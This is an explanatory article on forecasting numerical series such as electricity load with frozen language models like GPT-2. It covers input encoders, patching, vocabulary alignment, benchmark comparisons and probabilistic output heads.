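# Forecasting with frozen language models: training only the input encoder and the output head

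## What is a frozen language model forecaster?

A frozen language model forecaster uses a language model, a neural network trained on text, to predict numerical series such as electricity load or road traffic. The language model, called the backbone, is "frozen" because its weights stay fixed while developers train small components around it on forecasting data. An input encoder turns numbers into vectors that the backbone accepts, and an output head turns the backbone's final vectors into a forecast. Forecasting here means extending a series of measurements, not answering questions about future events.

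### The forecasting task

Suppose a utility records a town's electricity load every hour. At midnight on Sunday, it uses the last two weeks of readings (336 values), called the look-back window, to forecast the next two days (48 values), called the horizon. A point forecast gives one number for each future hour. A forecast distribution also gives the chances of other outcomes, such as a 10% chance that Tuesday's evening peak exceeds 400 megawatts. The utility needs these probabilities to decide how much spare capacity to hold.

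Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT-Eval*, define the task in its probabilistic form. The forecaster has to supply

$$p(Y_{t:t+h} \mid Y_{t-l:t},\, Z_{t-l:t+h})$$

where $Y$ is the series, $l$ the length of the look-back window, $h$ the horizon, and $Z$ any side information, such as a holiday calendar. Much of the work on frozen language models drops $Z$, handles one series at a time and gives only a point forecast.

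### What a language model does

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It first uses a lookup table to replace each token with a vector, called its embedding. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that many of these forecasters use, each embedding has 768 numbers. Its twelve layers then revise the vectors in turn, and the vectors each layer outputs are called that layer's hidden states.

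Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from every vector, compares queries with keys, and gives each position a weighted average of the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

with $d_k$ the length of a key. In GPT-2 a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. The feed-forward layer then transforms each position's vector separately. During training on text, an algorithm adjusts all the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

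GPT-2 can turn any sequence of 768-number vectors into hidden states, even if the vectors don't come from words. Only experiments can show whether those hidden states are useful for forecasting.

### The three parts

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models for Time-Series Forecasting* (Kumavat, Brunner and Flouris, 2026) describes a simple version built on GPT-2. It works as follows with the utility's two-week window.

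1. The system standardizes the 336 values, using the mean and standard deviation of the training data, and cuts them into 42 patches of eight hours each.
2. The input encoder multiplies each patch $p_k$ by a trained matrix and normalizes the result, $e_k = \text{LayerNorm}(W_p p_k + b_p)$. Each patch is now a vector of 768 numbers, the size of a word embedding.
3. The frozen backbone processes the 42 vectors as if they were 42 tokens.
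4. The output head takes the vector $z$ at the last position, which can draw on all the earlier ones, and computes all 48 future values at once: $\hat{y} = W_o z + b_o$.

Training compares the forecast with what happened and adjusts the encoder and the head. About 197,000 of the system's 124 million parameters (0.16%) are trained. Roughly three quarters of these are in an adapter, a small module between the backbone and the head. The method is therefore not quite input-output tuning, which changes only the encoder and the head.

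In this design the encoder handles one patch at a time and the head reads one position, so only the frozen attention layers can combine Monday's load with Thursday's. Other designs let the trained parts combine information from different times too. *Time-LLM* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), for example, joins the backbone's output vectors for all the patches and applies one linear layer to the result. A head like that makes it harder to tell how much of the forecasting the language model does.

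Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, froze GPT-2's attention and feed-forward layers and applied the model to images, protein sequences and bit strings. Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2023), in *One Fits All*, applied the same method to time series. *Time-LLM* followed later that year and kept the entire backbone frozen.

### What it is not

The simplest way to get a forecast from a language model is to type the numbers into a prompt and let the model continue the text. Gruver (2023) did this without any training in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*. The method depends on how a model splits digits into tokens. Jin and colleagues note that 0.61 may become four tokens in one model and three in another, and Gruver found that GPT-4 can forecast worse than the older GPT-3 for this reason. An input encoder avoids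 this problem because it doesn't convert the numbers to text.

Full fine-tuning uses the same encoder and head but also trains the backbone. LoRA is in between, because it keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small, low-rank correction to them. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (Roger, Legate and colleagues, 2026) compared input-output tuning, LoRA and full fine-tuning on one small language model, Qwen3-0.6B.

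The remaining alternative uses no text. A developer can train a small network from scratch on the series to be forecast, or train a large one on many series and apply it to new ones. Large networks of this kind, such as Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM, are called time-series foundation models. Aksu and colleagues published a collection of about 230 billion data points for training them.

### Measuring the error

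For a horizon of $H$ steps, with actual values $y_h$ and forecasts $\hat{y}_h$, the two basic measures are the mean squared error and the mean absolute error:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(y_h-\hat{y}_h)^2 \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}|y_h-\hat{y}_h|$$

MSE gives large errors more weight. One error of 20 megawatts raises it as much as four errors of 10. Both measures depend on the units of the series, so researchers often compute them on standardized values.

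The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) removes the units by dividing the forecast's MAE by a typical error of a very simple method, the seasonal naive forecast. For hourly load this method repeats the value from the same hour on the previous day. With $m$ steps in a season (24 for hourly data with a daily cycle) and $N$ training values $x_1,\dots,x_N$,

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE of the forecast}}{\frac{1}{N-m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{N}|x_i-x_{i-m}|}$$

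If a four-hour forecast is 300, 335, 340 and 345 megawatts and the actual load is 310, 330, 350 and 340, the absolute errors are 10, 5, 10 and 5. The MAE is therefore 7.5 megawatts and the MSE is 62.5. If the load in the training data differs from the load 24 hours earlier by 12 megawatts on average, the MASE is 7.5 / 12 = 0.625.

A forecast can have a MASE below 1 and still be less accurate than the seasonal naive forecast, although Kumavat and colleagues describe any score below 1 as beating it. MASE divides a method's test error by the seasonal naive forecast's error on the training data, and the test period may be easier or harder to forecast. On an electricity dataset, with a 336-hour window and a 48-hour horizon, their frozen GPT-2 system scored 0.152, while the seasonal naive forecast did better, scoring 0.098 on the same hours. The safe comparison is between two methods' scores on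 the same test data.

### Baselines and datasets

Two trained models are the usual baselines. Zeng, Chen and colleagues introduced DLinear in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022). DLinear splits the look-back window into a smooth trend, computed as a moving average over 25 steps, and a remainder. It multiplies each by its own matrix and adds the two results. For a window of 336 steps and a horizon of 96, the matrices have about 64,500 weights in total. The model has no attention and no hidden layers. Linear models this simple beat the specialized forecasting transformers of the time on nearly every benchmark, often by 20% to 50%.

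PatchTST, introduced in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), is a small transformer trained from scratch on patches of 16 time steps. It treats each variable as a separate series but uses the same weights for all of them. Its mean squared error was about a fifth lower than that of the best earlier transformers. The patching used in frozen language model forecasters comes from PatchTST, so replacing the language model in one of them with a small trained transformer gives something close to PatchTST.

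The table lists the datasets that most papers share. The ETT sets record the oil temperature and load of power-grid transformers. The errors are MSE on standardized values for a 96-step horizon. The figures for DLinear and for repeating the last observed value come from Zeng and colleagues, and those for PatchTST come from Nie and colleagues. DLinear and PatchTST both use an input window of 336 steps.

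| Dataset | Variables | Time steps | Interval | Last value | DLinear | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 7 | 17,420 | 1 hour | 1.295 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| ETTh2 | 7 | 17,420 | 1 hour | 0.432 | 0.289 | 0.274 |
| ETTm1 | 7 | 69,680 | 15 minutes | 1.214 | 0.299 | 0.290 |
| ETTm2 | 7 | 69,680 | 15 minutes | 0.266 | 0.167 | 0.165 |
| Weather | 21 | 52,696 | 10 minutes | 0.259 | 0.176 | 0.152 |
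| Electricity | 321 | 26,304 | 1 hour | 1.588 | 0.140 | 0.130 |
| Traffic | 862 | 17,544 | 1 hour | 2.723 | 0.410 | 0.367 |
| Exchange | 8 | 7,588 | 1 day | 0.081 | 0.081 | – |

Repeating yesterday's value predicts exchange rates as well as DLinear does at this horizon, so a good score on that dataset is weak evidence that a model is good. On the four ETT datasets, a linear model and a transformer differ by at most about 5%. Many of the claims made for language models are based on differences of this size.

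The GIFT-Eval collection is a broader test, with 23 datasets containing 144,000 series and 177 million data points, from seven domains and at intervals from seconds to years. Aksu and colleagues score each model on 97 combinations of dataset, interval and horizon, and divide its errors by those of the seasonal naive forecast. One measure is CRPS, which grades a whole forecast distribution and is better when lower. In the first results, the largest Chronos model had a lower CRPS than PatchTST on short horizons (0.586 against 0.628) but a much higher one on long horizons (0.621 against 0.437). The comparison included no frozen language model, and the training data of Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM partly overlapped with the test data.

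### Why people try it, and what they dispute

The most common argument for this approach is that time series data are scarce. Zhou and colleagues note that far less time series data than text is available for training, and propose reusing a pretrained language model. If this works, it should help most when the forecaster has little training data. Jin and colleagues report this pattern. *Time-LLM*'s average MSE was 1.4% below PatchTST's with the full training data and about 20% below with only 5% of it. However, one dataset, ETTh2, accounts for about two thirds of the gap with 5% of the data, and PatchTST was slightly ahead on Traffic.

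Some evidence also suggests that a shortage of data did not hold back earlier forecasting transformers. When Zeng and colleagues cut the Traffic training set from about 12,300 hours to 8,760, the errors of two such models fell in seven of eight cases. The cut was mild and involved only one dataset, so the result weakens the data-shortage explanation but does not refute it.

Frozen language models are also attractive because training them takes fewer resources. *Time-LLM* trains fewer than 6.6 million parameters, about 0.1% of the number in its backbone, the seven-billion-parameter Llama. Resource use falls by less than the number of trained parameters does, because every training step still runs the data through the frozen layers.

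Some researchers want one model for text and numbers, which could take a maintenance notice as input along with the load curve, or generate a written explanation of its forecast. Freezing the backbone is appealing here because it preserves all of the model's ability with text. Recent work does not always freeze it, though. *Lotus* (2026) combines forecasting with captioning and question answering about time series, but adapts its language model with LoRA.

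Researchers disagree mainly about what, if anything, carries over from text to numbers. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) raised the question, and Roger and colleagues describe the evidence since then as contradictory. Some studies find little benefit from language training and attribute the models' performance to the transformer architecture or to the way the numbers are fed into it. Others find large gains when data are scarce or when the test series differ from the training series. Kumavat and colleagues did find a benefit, but they leave open whether training on text produces general machinery for handling sequences or merely leaves the weight matrices numerically better conditioned than random ones.

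The other open question is when the approach fails. In the same experiments, with a 96-step window and a 48-step horizon, the frozen system was more accurate than the seasonal naive forecast on ETTm1, with a MASE of 0.202 against 0.624. It was less accurate on ETTh2, which has the same kind of data at hourly intervals, with a MASE of 1.989 against 1.493. Each score comes from a single forecast from one point in the series, so some of the contrast may be luck. Over all 63 combinations of dataset, window and horizon, the system's average rank among eight methods was 3.89, behind PatchTST at 2.83 and DLinear at 2.87. It did not differ significantly from either of them or from the seasonal naive forecast.

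## How do numbers get into a model trained on text?

Suppose the utility's window is the last 192 hourly load readings, or eight days. The usual input encoder rescales the readings, cuts them into 24 patches of eight hours and projects each patch to a vector of 768 numbers, the size GPT-2 takes as input. Some researchers add vocabulary alignment, which pushes these vectors toward the language model's word embeddings. Patch vectors can work without this step, and the main experiments on it do not isolate a benefit.

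### Rescaling each window

A system can standardize every window with the mean and standard deviation of the training data, as the simple GPT-2 forecaster of Kumavat and colleagues does. If the town then grows, its readings drift out of the range on which the encoder trained. Most frozen language model forecasters avoid this with reversible instance normalization (RevIN), a 2021 method that takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from the window itself:

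$$\tilde{x}_t = \frac{x_t-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} \qquad\qquad \hat{y}_h = \mu + \sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}\;\tilde{y}_h$$

The left formula applies to the input and the right one to the output of the head, $\tilde{y}_h$. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when all values in the window are equal. The full method also applies a trained scale and shift to each variable and reverses both at the output.

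If the window has a mean of 320 megawatts and a standard deviation of 40, a reading of 400 enters the model as 2.0. Reversing this scaling turns an output of 1.5 into a forecast of 380 megawatts. A head that outputs only zeros therefore forecasts the window's mean, so the trained parts only have to learn departures from it.

RevIN discards information too. If a summer week and a winter week have the same shape but are 100 megawatts apart, the encoder receives identical inputs, and the two forecasts differ by exactly 100 megawatts. If load behaves differently near the grid's capacity, the encoder can't represent that difference. RevIN is also sensitive to outliers. One faulty reading of 4,000 megawatts would raise the standard deviation of this window from 40 to about 270 and shrink the daily cycle to a seventh of its normal size.

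### One series at a time

Most of these systems treat each variable as a separate series, as PatchTST does, an approach called channel independence. An ETTh1 window with seven variables becomes seven sequences of patches, and a Traffic window becomes 862. One encoder can then handle datasets with any number of variables, and it gets more training examples from each. However, the forecast for one variable cannot use data from another, so temperature readings cannot improve a load forecast.

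Zheng, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis*, blame this design for poor results in classification. They adapted *Time-LLM* to classify multivariate series from ten datasets, and it labelled 38% of the series correctly, compared with 72% for *One Fits All*. Their other versions of *Time-LLM*, including one with no language model, scored between 35% and 41%, so the problem seems to lie in the parts around the language model.

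### From patches to vectors

Cutting 192 values into patches of eight gives 24 patches, and three of them make a day. Attention compares every position with every other, so 24 positions need 576 comparisons where 192 single values would need 36,864. Patches can also overlap. With patch length $L_p$ and a step of $S$ between patch starts, Jin and colleagues give the number of patches in a window of length $T$ as

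$$P = \left\lfloor \frac{T-L_p}{S} \right\rfloor + 2$$

The formula gives 25 patches for this window, not 24, because the procedure from PatchTST first pads the end of the window with copies of the last value.

Patch length seems to matter little. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability*, trained an encoder and a head around a frozen GPT-2 on about 100 million samples and tested the system on seven datasets not used in training. Shortening the patches from 96 values to 48, 32 or 24 raised or lowered the mean squared error by at most 6% on any dataset. However, the shorter patches also required the system to forecast in several rounds, feeding its own output back in, so the encoder was not the only thing that changed.

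The last step projects each patch to the model's width. For patches of eight values, a linear encoder does this with a matrix of 768 rows and 8 columns plus 768 added constants, for a total of 6,912 trained weights. GPT-2 then adds a position vector to each patch vector, so the same eight values produce different inputs on Monday and on Thursday.

Eight readings determine all 768 numbers in each patch vector, so the vector has only eight degrees of freedom. Zhang and colleagues use a small two-layer network (an MLP) instead of the single matrix. An MLP can respond to a combination of values, such as a spike followed by a drop, in a way that a linear map cannot, but it still cannot add information that the readings lack.

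### Bins and digits

Chronos, a time-series foundation model, turns each value into a token. It divides the values in a window by their mean absolute value, sorts the results into a fixed set of bins, and gives each bin its own token, as described in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (Qiu, Tong and colleagues, 2026). A designer can attach the same kind of encoder to a frozen language model by training a new embedding for each bin.

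With 1,024 bins and GPT-2's width, the embedding table has 786,432 weights. Their initial values don't reflect the order of the bins, so training has to establish that bin 500 lies next to bin 501. Binning also introduces rounding error, which depends on the normalization. Suppose the bins are equally wide and cover scaled values from −15 to 15. If the system divides the load by its mean absolute value of 320 megawatts, each bin spans about 9 megawatts, and one standard deviation of load covers only about four bins. If the system instead subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and uses a range of −5 to 5, each bin spans 0.4 megawatts.

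When Zhang and colleagues trained three foundation models on the same data, Chronos had a slightly higher error on ETTh1 (0.426) than Timer (0.412) and Moirai (0.416), which use patches. They suggest that rounding values into bins is partly responsible. But Chronos has a different architecture, and it beat Timer on Electricity, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of binning alone.

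Writing the numbers as text needs no trained encoder, but it uses far more positions. If each reading takes four tokens (three digits and a separator), the window fills 768 of GPT-2's 1,024 positions. The last digit of a reading takes up as much room as the first, although it is mostly noise. Output is also slow, because a 48-hour forecast requires generating 192 tokens one after another.

| Encoding of 192 values | Positions | Attention comparisons | Trained input weights |
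|---|---|---|---|
| Patches of eight, linear projection | 24 | 576 | 6,912 |
| 1,024 bins | 192 | 36,864 | 786,432 |
| Digits as text | 768 | 589,824 | 0 |

Jin and colleagues report much larger errors when numbers are entered as digits than as patches. On ETTh2, Gruver's text method had a mean squared error of 0.992, while *Time-LLM* had 0.353 after training on ETTh1, a closely related series. Gruver's method was not trained on any series, so the gap reflects *Time-LLM*'s training as well as the difference in encoding.

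### What One Fits All trains

*One Fits All*, by Zhou and colleagues, is the simpler of the two designs that later work builds on. It normalizes the window, cuts it into patches, projects them linearly and passes them through the first six layers of GPT-2. A linear head then produces the forecast, and no step involves words.

The attention and feed-forward weights stay fixed, but training does change two things inside the backbone. One is the table of position vectors. It has 1,024 rows, of which a window of 24 patches uses only 24. The other is the set of normalization layers, which rescale a vector $v$ before the frozen weights act on it:

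$$\text{LayerNorm}(v) = \gamma \odot \frac{v-\text{mean}(v)}{\text{sd}(v)} + \beta$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained vectors of 768 numbers. Six layers of GPT-2 and the final normalization contain only about 20,000 such numbers, but these can amplify or suppress any of the 768 coordinates at every layer. *One Fits All* therefore trains more than the input encoder and output head, so its results cannot show how a fully frozen backbone performs.

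### Time-LLM's text prototypes

*Time-LLM* leaves the language model unchanged and does more processing at the input. Jin and colleagues argue that a language model can apply its knowledge to a series only if the series is in a form close to language. Their method, which they call reprogramming, builds the input vectors from the model's own word embeddings in three steps.

1. A linear layer turns each patch into a short vector, with 16 numbers in most of their experiments. Together these vectors form the matrix $\hat{X}$.
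2. A trained matrix $W$ mixes the word embeddings $E$ into a smaller set of text prototypes, $E' = WE$. There are 1,000 prototypes for most long-horizon datasets and 100 for short horizons.
3. Cross-attention lets each patch draw on the prototypes. It is the same operation as ordinary attention, except that the queries come from the patches while the keys and values come from the prototypes.

For each of the eight attention heads, numbered $k$, the calculation is

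$$Q_k = \hat{X}W_k^Q, \qquad K_k = E'W_k^K, \qquad V_k = E'W_k^V$$

$$Z_k = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_kK_k^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_k$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. With 24 patches and 1,000 prototypes, $Q_kK_k^{\top}$ is a table of 24,000 match scores. The softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1, so every patch receives a weighted average of the prototype values. A final trained matrix joins the eight heads and widens the result to the width of the language model. In the authors' illustration, a patch that rises briefly and then falls steadily combines a prototype for "short up" with one for "steady down".

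The system puts a text prompt before these vectors and runs both through the frozen Llama model. It then discards the outputs at the prompt's positions, and the output head computes the forecast from the rest.

The formula does not guarantee that the new vectors resemble word embeddings. They are built from word embeddings, but $W_k^V$ and the final matrix can move them anywhere, and training minimizes only forecast error. The weighted average may also be a bottleneck, because its output always stays within the range of the prototype values. If the swings in a patch double, a linear encoder doubles its response, while cross-attention can only shift weight from some prototypes to others.

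The module is also larger than it looks. Llama's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so with 1,000 prototypes the matrix $W$ alone has 32 million weights. Jin and colleagues report a total of 6.6 million trained parameters, which is possible only with far fewer prototypes. Zheng and colleagues count 92 million parameters in their copy of *Time-LLM* after removing the language model.

### The authors' evidence for prototypes

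When Jin and colleagues removed the module, the mean squared error on ETTh1 and ETTm1, at horizons of 96 and 192 steps, rose by about 10% on average. It rose by about 20% when the system had little training data. This is the most direct evidence for vocabulary alignment, but it covers only two datasets, both from the same source. Removing the module also removes a large share of the trained weights, so a module of the same size that had nothing to do with words might have helped as much.

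They also inspected which prototypes the patches used. In one example with 48 patches and 100 prototypes, only a few prototypes had much weight, and some of these were related to words that describe time series. The example covers one dataset and shows ten prototypes chosen at random, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

Jin and colleagues report that *Time-LLM* was also more accurate than *One Fits All*, by 12% on average, but part of that lead comes from an error in their table. They list errors of 0.376, 0.416, 0.442 and 0.477 for *One Fits All* at the four horizons on ETTh1, which average 0.428, but they print an average of 0.465. Their averages for the other ETT datasets are also too high. With the correct averages, *Time-LLM* leads by 5% to 7% on seven datasets and by 25% on a small dataset of influenza cases.

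The two systems also used different language models, the full Llama for *Time-LLM* and six layers of GPT-2 for *One Fits All*. Jin and colleagues also ran *Time-LLM* on six layers of GPT-2, and the table shows those results beside the ones they list for *One Fits All*.

| Dataset and horizon | One Fits All, GPT-2 | Time-LLM, GPT-2 | Time-LLM, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, 96 steps | 0.376 | 0.394 | 0.362 |
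| ETTh1, 192 steps | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.398 |
| ETTm1, 96 steps | 0.292 | 0.311 | 0.272 |
| ETTm1, 192 steps | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.310 |

On the same backbone, the system with prototypes and a prompt did 3% to 7% worse than the one with plain patches and trained normalization layers. Small differences in set-up could explain this gap, but the results are no evidence that the prototypes account for *Time-LLM*'s lead.

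### Principal components of the vocabulary

Other systems replace the learned prototypes with principal components of the word embeddings, which are the directions along which the embeddings vary most. Qiu and colleagues compute these directions once from the embedding table and keep a small number of them. The patches then attend to the components just as *Time-LLM*'s patches attend to prototypes. The components need no training, so the large matrix $W$ is unnecessary. But principal component analysis ranks directions by how much words differ along them, which may have nothing to do with load curves.

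CALF, a 2024 system, has two parallel branches. According to Zheng and colleagues, one branch mixes the patches with the components and feeds the result to a frozen language model. The other feeds plain patches to a copy of the model adapted with LoRA, and an extra training term pulls the two branches' outputs together. Because LoRA adapts the second copy, CALF as a whole is not frozen.

### Do the patches end up among the words?

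Zheng and colleagues set out the reasoning behind alignment as an inequality. Let $s$ be vectors from text, $t^*$ the encoded patches, and $f$ the language model. If $f$ never stretches distances by more than a factor $K$, then

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[f(s)]-\mathbb{E}[f(t^*)]\,\bigr| \le K\,W_1(s,t^*)$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. Patches distributed like words therefore produce outputs that are, on average, like those for words.

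That is a weak reason to expect better forecasts, because the inequality concerns average outputs and a forecast depends on how the outputs differ between patches. An encoder that ignored the readings and mapped each patch to a randomly chosen word could bring the distance close to zero, but the forecasts would be useless.

To see what existing encoders do, Zheng and colleagues plotted word vectors and patch vectors in two dimensions using UMAP, which tries to keep neighboring points together. When *One Fits All* was trained on ETTh1, the center of the patch vectors moved onto the center of the word vectors, but the patch vectors kept their own spread and structure. Zheng and colleagues call this "pseudo-alignment" and report the same pattern for *Time-LLM*. The arrangement of the patch vectors also looked similar whether the language model had pretrained or random weights.

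The maps show that two clouds can share a center without matching. They do not show whether the mismatch does any harm. They also do not measure how far apart the clouds are, because UMAP distorts distances, and Zheng and colleagues give no value for $W_1$. *One Fits All* is an odd main example, since it is not designed to align patches with words.

Zheng and colleagues propose a tentative fix for this, a "mixer" that selects some word embeddings, places them beside the patches and blends the two with small trained networks before the language model. With the mixer, the patches on the maps followed the outline of the cloud of word embeddings. Zheng and colleagues added it to four systems and tested each on ETTh1 and the influenza data. The average error fell in six of the eight cases, including by 18% for CALF on influenza, but stayed level in one and rose by 4% for *Time-LLM* on influenza.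 The mixer adds trained layers that can do some of the forecasting, so the gains may not come from the word embeddings at all.

*Lifting Manifolds to Mitigate Pseudo-Alignment in LLM4TS* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, attributes the problem to the low dimensionality of time series. Transformers tend to push their vectors into a narrow cone of directions, and the paper argues that patch vectors with few degrees of freedom then look aligned with language when they are not. An eight-value patch passed through a linear encoder produces such a vector. If so, the remedy is a richer representation of the series, and high similarity between patches and words does not by itself show that alignment has succeeded.

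### Does alignment reduce the error?

Zhang and colleagues mapped the patch vectors from their frozen GPT-2 system and found that they lay outside the region of GPT-2's vocabulary, with almost no overlap. They then added *Time-LLM*'s cross-attention with 1,000 vocabulary items and retrained the encoder and head on the same data. The patch vectors moved into the vocabulary region, but the error rose on all seven test datasets.

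They also tried replacing each patch with the single most similar word. The sequences looked like noise (one was "le le st t le le ill"), and the errors were about as high. The table gives the mean squared errors for a 96-step forecast on datasets absent from training. The last column shows the errors when plain patches go into a GPT-2 whose weights Zhang and colleagues replaced with diagonal matrices, intended to pass the input through almost unchanged.

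| Dataset | Plain patches | Cross-attention to words | Nearest word | Plain patches, diagonal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.476 | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.802 |
| ETTh2 | 0.273 | 0.373 | 0.380 | 0.381 |
| ETTm1 | 0.542 | 0.731 | 0.747 | 0.745 |
| ETTm2 | 0.209 | 0.318 | 0.324 | 0.323 |
| Traffic | 0.639 | 1.465 | 1.502 | 1.508 |
| Electricity | 0.263 | 0.896 | 0.918 | 0.921 |
| Exchange | 0.131 | 0.540 | 0.551 | 0.553 |

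The first column shows that patches do not have to resemble words. The plain encoder placed them well outside the vocabulary and still had by far the lowest errors in the table.

The other columns are harder to interpret, because three different systems have errors within 3% of each other on every dataset. Those errors are also suspiciously high. When Zhang and colleagues put a single linear layer between a narrower encoder and head, the error on Electricity was 0.253, so a system that passed its input through should not score 0.921. An error near 0.9 is close to what a flat line would get if the data are standardized. Very little information about the patches probably reached the head in any of the three systems. If so, the experiment shows that this way of aligning patches can fail badly with a frozen GPT-2, but not that vectors close to words are worse inputs in general.

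The results of Qiu and colleagues support that narrower reading. They also used a frozen GPT-2, aligned the patches with principal components, and trained on 55 datasets. Their system forecast well, even on datasets it had not trained on, so alignment need not destroy the information in a patch. Several differences, including shorter patches and a text prompt, might explain why theirs worked when Zhang and colleagues' did not.

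Qiu and colleagues state that aligning before the language model works better in over 90% of tasks. Their tables show a smaller share. After training on all the datasets together, the aligned system had the lower mean squared error in 29 of 40 combinations of dataset and horizon. It also had the lower average on 15 of 17 datasets, though by 0.001 on three of them. When Qwen-3 0.6B replaced GPT-2, the aligned system had the higher average error on both familiar datasets (0.485 against 0.477) and new ones (0.541 against 0.525).

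More importantly, the comparison changes two things at once. The aligned system keeps the language model frozen, while the other system uses plain patches and fine-tunes the language model. Freezing alone could explain the advantage, because a fine-tuned model overfits more easily. Qiu and colleagues note that, when they trained on one dataset at a time, the gap was widest on small datasets prone to overfitting, as expected if freezing were the cause. Their comparison does not include a frozen model with plain patches, which would separate the two explanations.

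A cleaner test would train three encoders on the same data around the same frozen model: a plain projection, cross-attention to word embeddings, and cross-attention to an equal number of random vectors. If the word embeddings did no better than the random vectors, any gain over the plain projection would come from the extra trained layers, not the vocabulary.

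## How does the output head produce a forecast with uncertainty?

A point head outputs one number for each future step, while a distribution head outputs numbers that define a probability distribution, such as its center and width. Switching between them changes the last layer and the training loss but not the frozen backbone. In tests on other kinds of backbone, several distribution heads work about equally well. How reliable their probabilities are on a frozen language model is largely unknown, because the main papers that attach such heads do not measure it.

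### Reading out the hidden states

For the utility's window of 192 readings, GPT-2 returns 24 vectors of 768 numbers, one for each patch. The simplest head uses only the last vector, as in the GPT-2 system of Kumavat and colleagues. A linear layer that maps this vector to 48 hourly values has 36,912 weights.

A head can also average the vectors, as *PaP-NF* (Kim and Hur, 2026) does with a frozen Llama model of eight billion parameters. Each position in the model attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the first patch's vector reflects eight hours of data, while the last reflects all eight days. The average gives them equal weight. *PaP-NF* also puts five trained vectors before the patches and includes the outputs at those positions in the average. Because these positions come before the patches, they receive no information from them and add the same constant for every series.

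Flattening the sequence into one long vector, as *Time-LLM* does, gives 18,432 numbers for 24 patches and increases the linear layer to 884,784 weights. This keeps the order of the patches, but the head then works with only one window length and is more likely to overfit a small dataset.

The output head can use a linear layer or an MLP. In *Using Pre-trained LLMs for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, Wolff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried both with GPT-2. Their median forecasts had 12% lower error with MLPs, but they changed the encoder and the head together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the head.

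### All steps at once or one at a time

A direct head forecasts all 48 hours in one pass. The alternative is to forecast one step or patch, append it to the window and run the model again. This works for any horizon, but each round builds on the errors of earlier rounds.

Suppose each hourly forecast adds an error with a standard deviation of 5 megawatts, and every error carries over in full to the next hour. After 16 hours the standard deviation is $5\sqrt{16} = 20$ megawatts. If the system feeds back only its median forecast, it treats that forecast as a measurement and still reports a standard deviation of 5 megawatts. Its 80% interval then extends 6.4 megawatts on either side of the forecast and contains the actual load only about 25% of the time.

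*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared two remedies on time-series foundation models. Branching continues the forecast separately from each predicted quantile. The trajectory method draws a random value from each round's distribution, feeds it back, and repeats the whole forecast many times. Both left the models overconfident at long horizons, and more so when each round covered fewer steps. With branching and rounds of 16 or 32 steps, the share of actual values that fell inside the intervals was often at least 15 percentage points too low. The trajectory method was generally better calibrated than branching, and two models that forecast the whole horizon without feedback, TiRex and YingLong, tended to be better still.

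Sampling trajectories takes a lot of computation when the frozen backbone is large. At eight hours per round, 100 trajectories over 48 hours take 600 passes through the language model, compared with one for a direct head. But trajectories also show how the load in one hour depends on the load in another, which most direct heads don't. Suppose the load has a 10% chance of exceeding 400 megawatts in each of two evening hours. The chance that it does so at least once could be anywhere from 10% to 20%, and separate hourly distributions don't determine where in that range it falls. The share of sampled trajectories that exceed 400 megawatts in at least one of the two hours estimates it directly.

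### Gaussian, Student-t and mixture heads

The most familiar distribution head gives the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a Gaussian for each future step. A function such as softplus, $\log(1+e^b)$, keeps $\sigma$ positive. Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the value $y$ that actually occurred:

$$-\log p(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

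The first term penalizes wide distributions, and the second penalizes errors. For a given $\mu$, the expected loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the expected squared error. The head therefore learns to widen its forecast in situations where its errors have tended to be large.

A Gaussian makes large surprises very expensive. An outcome six standard deviations from the mean adds 18 to the loss. A few such outliers in the training data push $\sigma$ up, and ordinary days then get intervals that are too wide. The Student-t distribution has heavier tails, controlled by a third parameter $\nu$:

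$$-\log p(y) = \log\sigma + \frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\!\left(1+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\nu\sigma^2}\right) + c(\nu)$$

where $c(\nu)$ does not depend on $y$. With $\nu = 3$, an outcome six scale units from the center adds only about 5.1.

Both distributions have a single symmetric peak. If a factory in the town may or may not run a night shift, the load has two likely values and few in between. A mixture head can represent this by combining $K$ Gaussians with weights $\pi_k$ that add up to 1:

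$$-\log p(y) = -\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(y;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)$$

With four components, it produces 12 numbers per step, or 576 for the two-day forecast.

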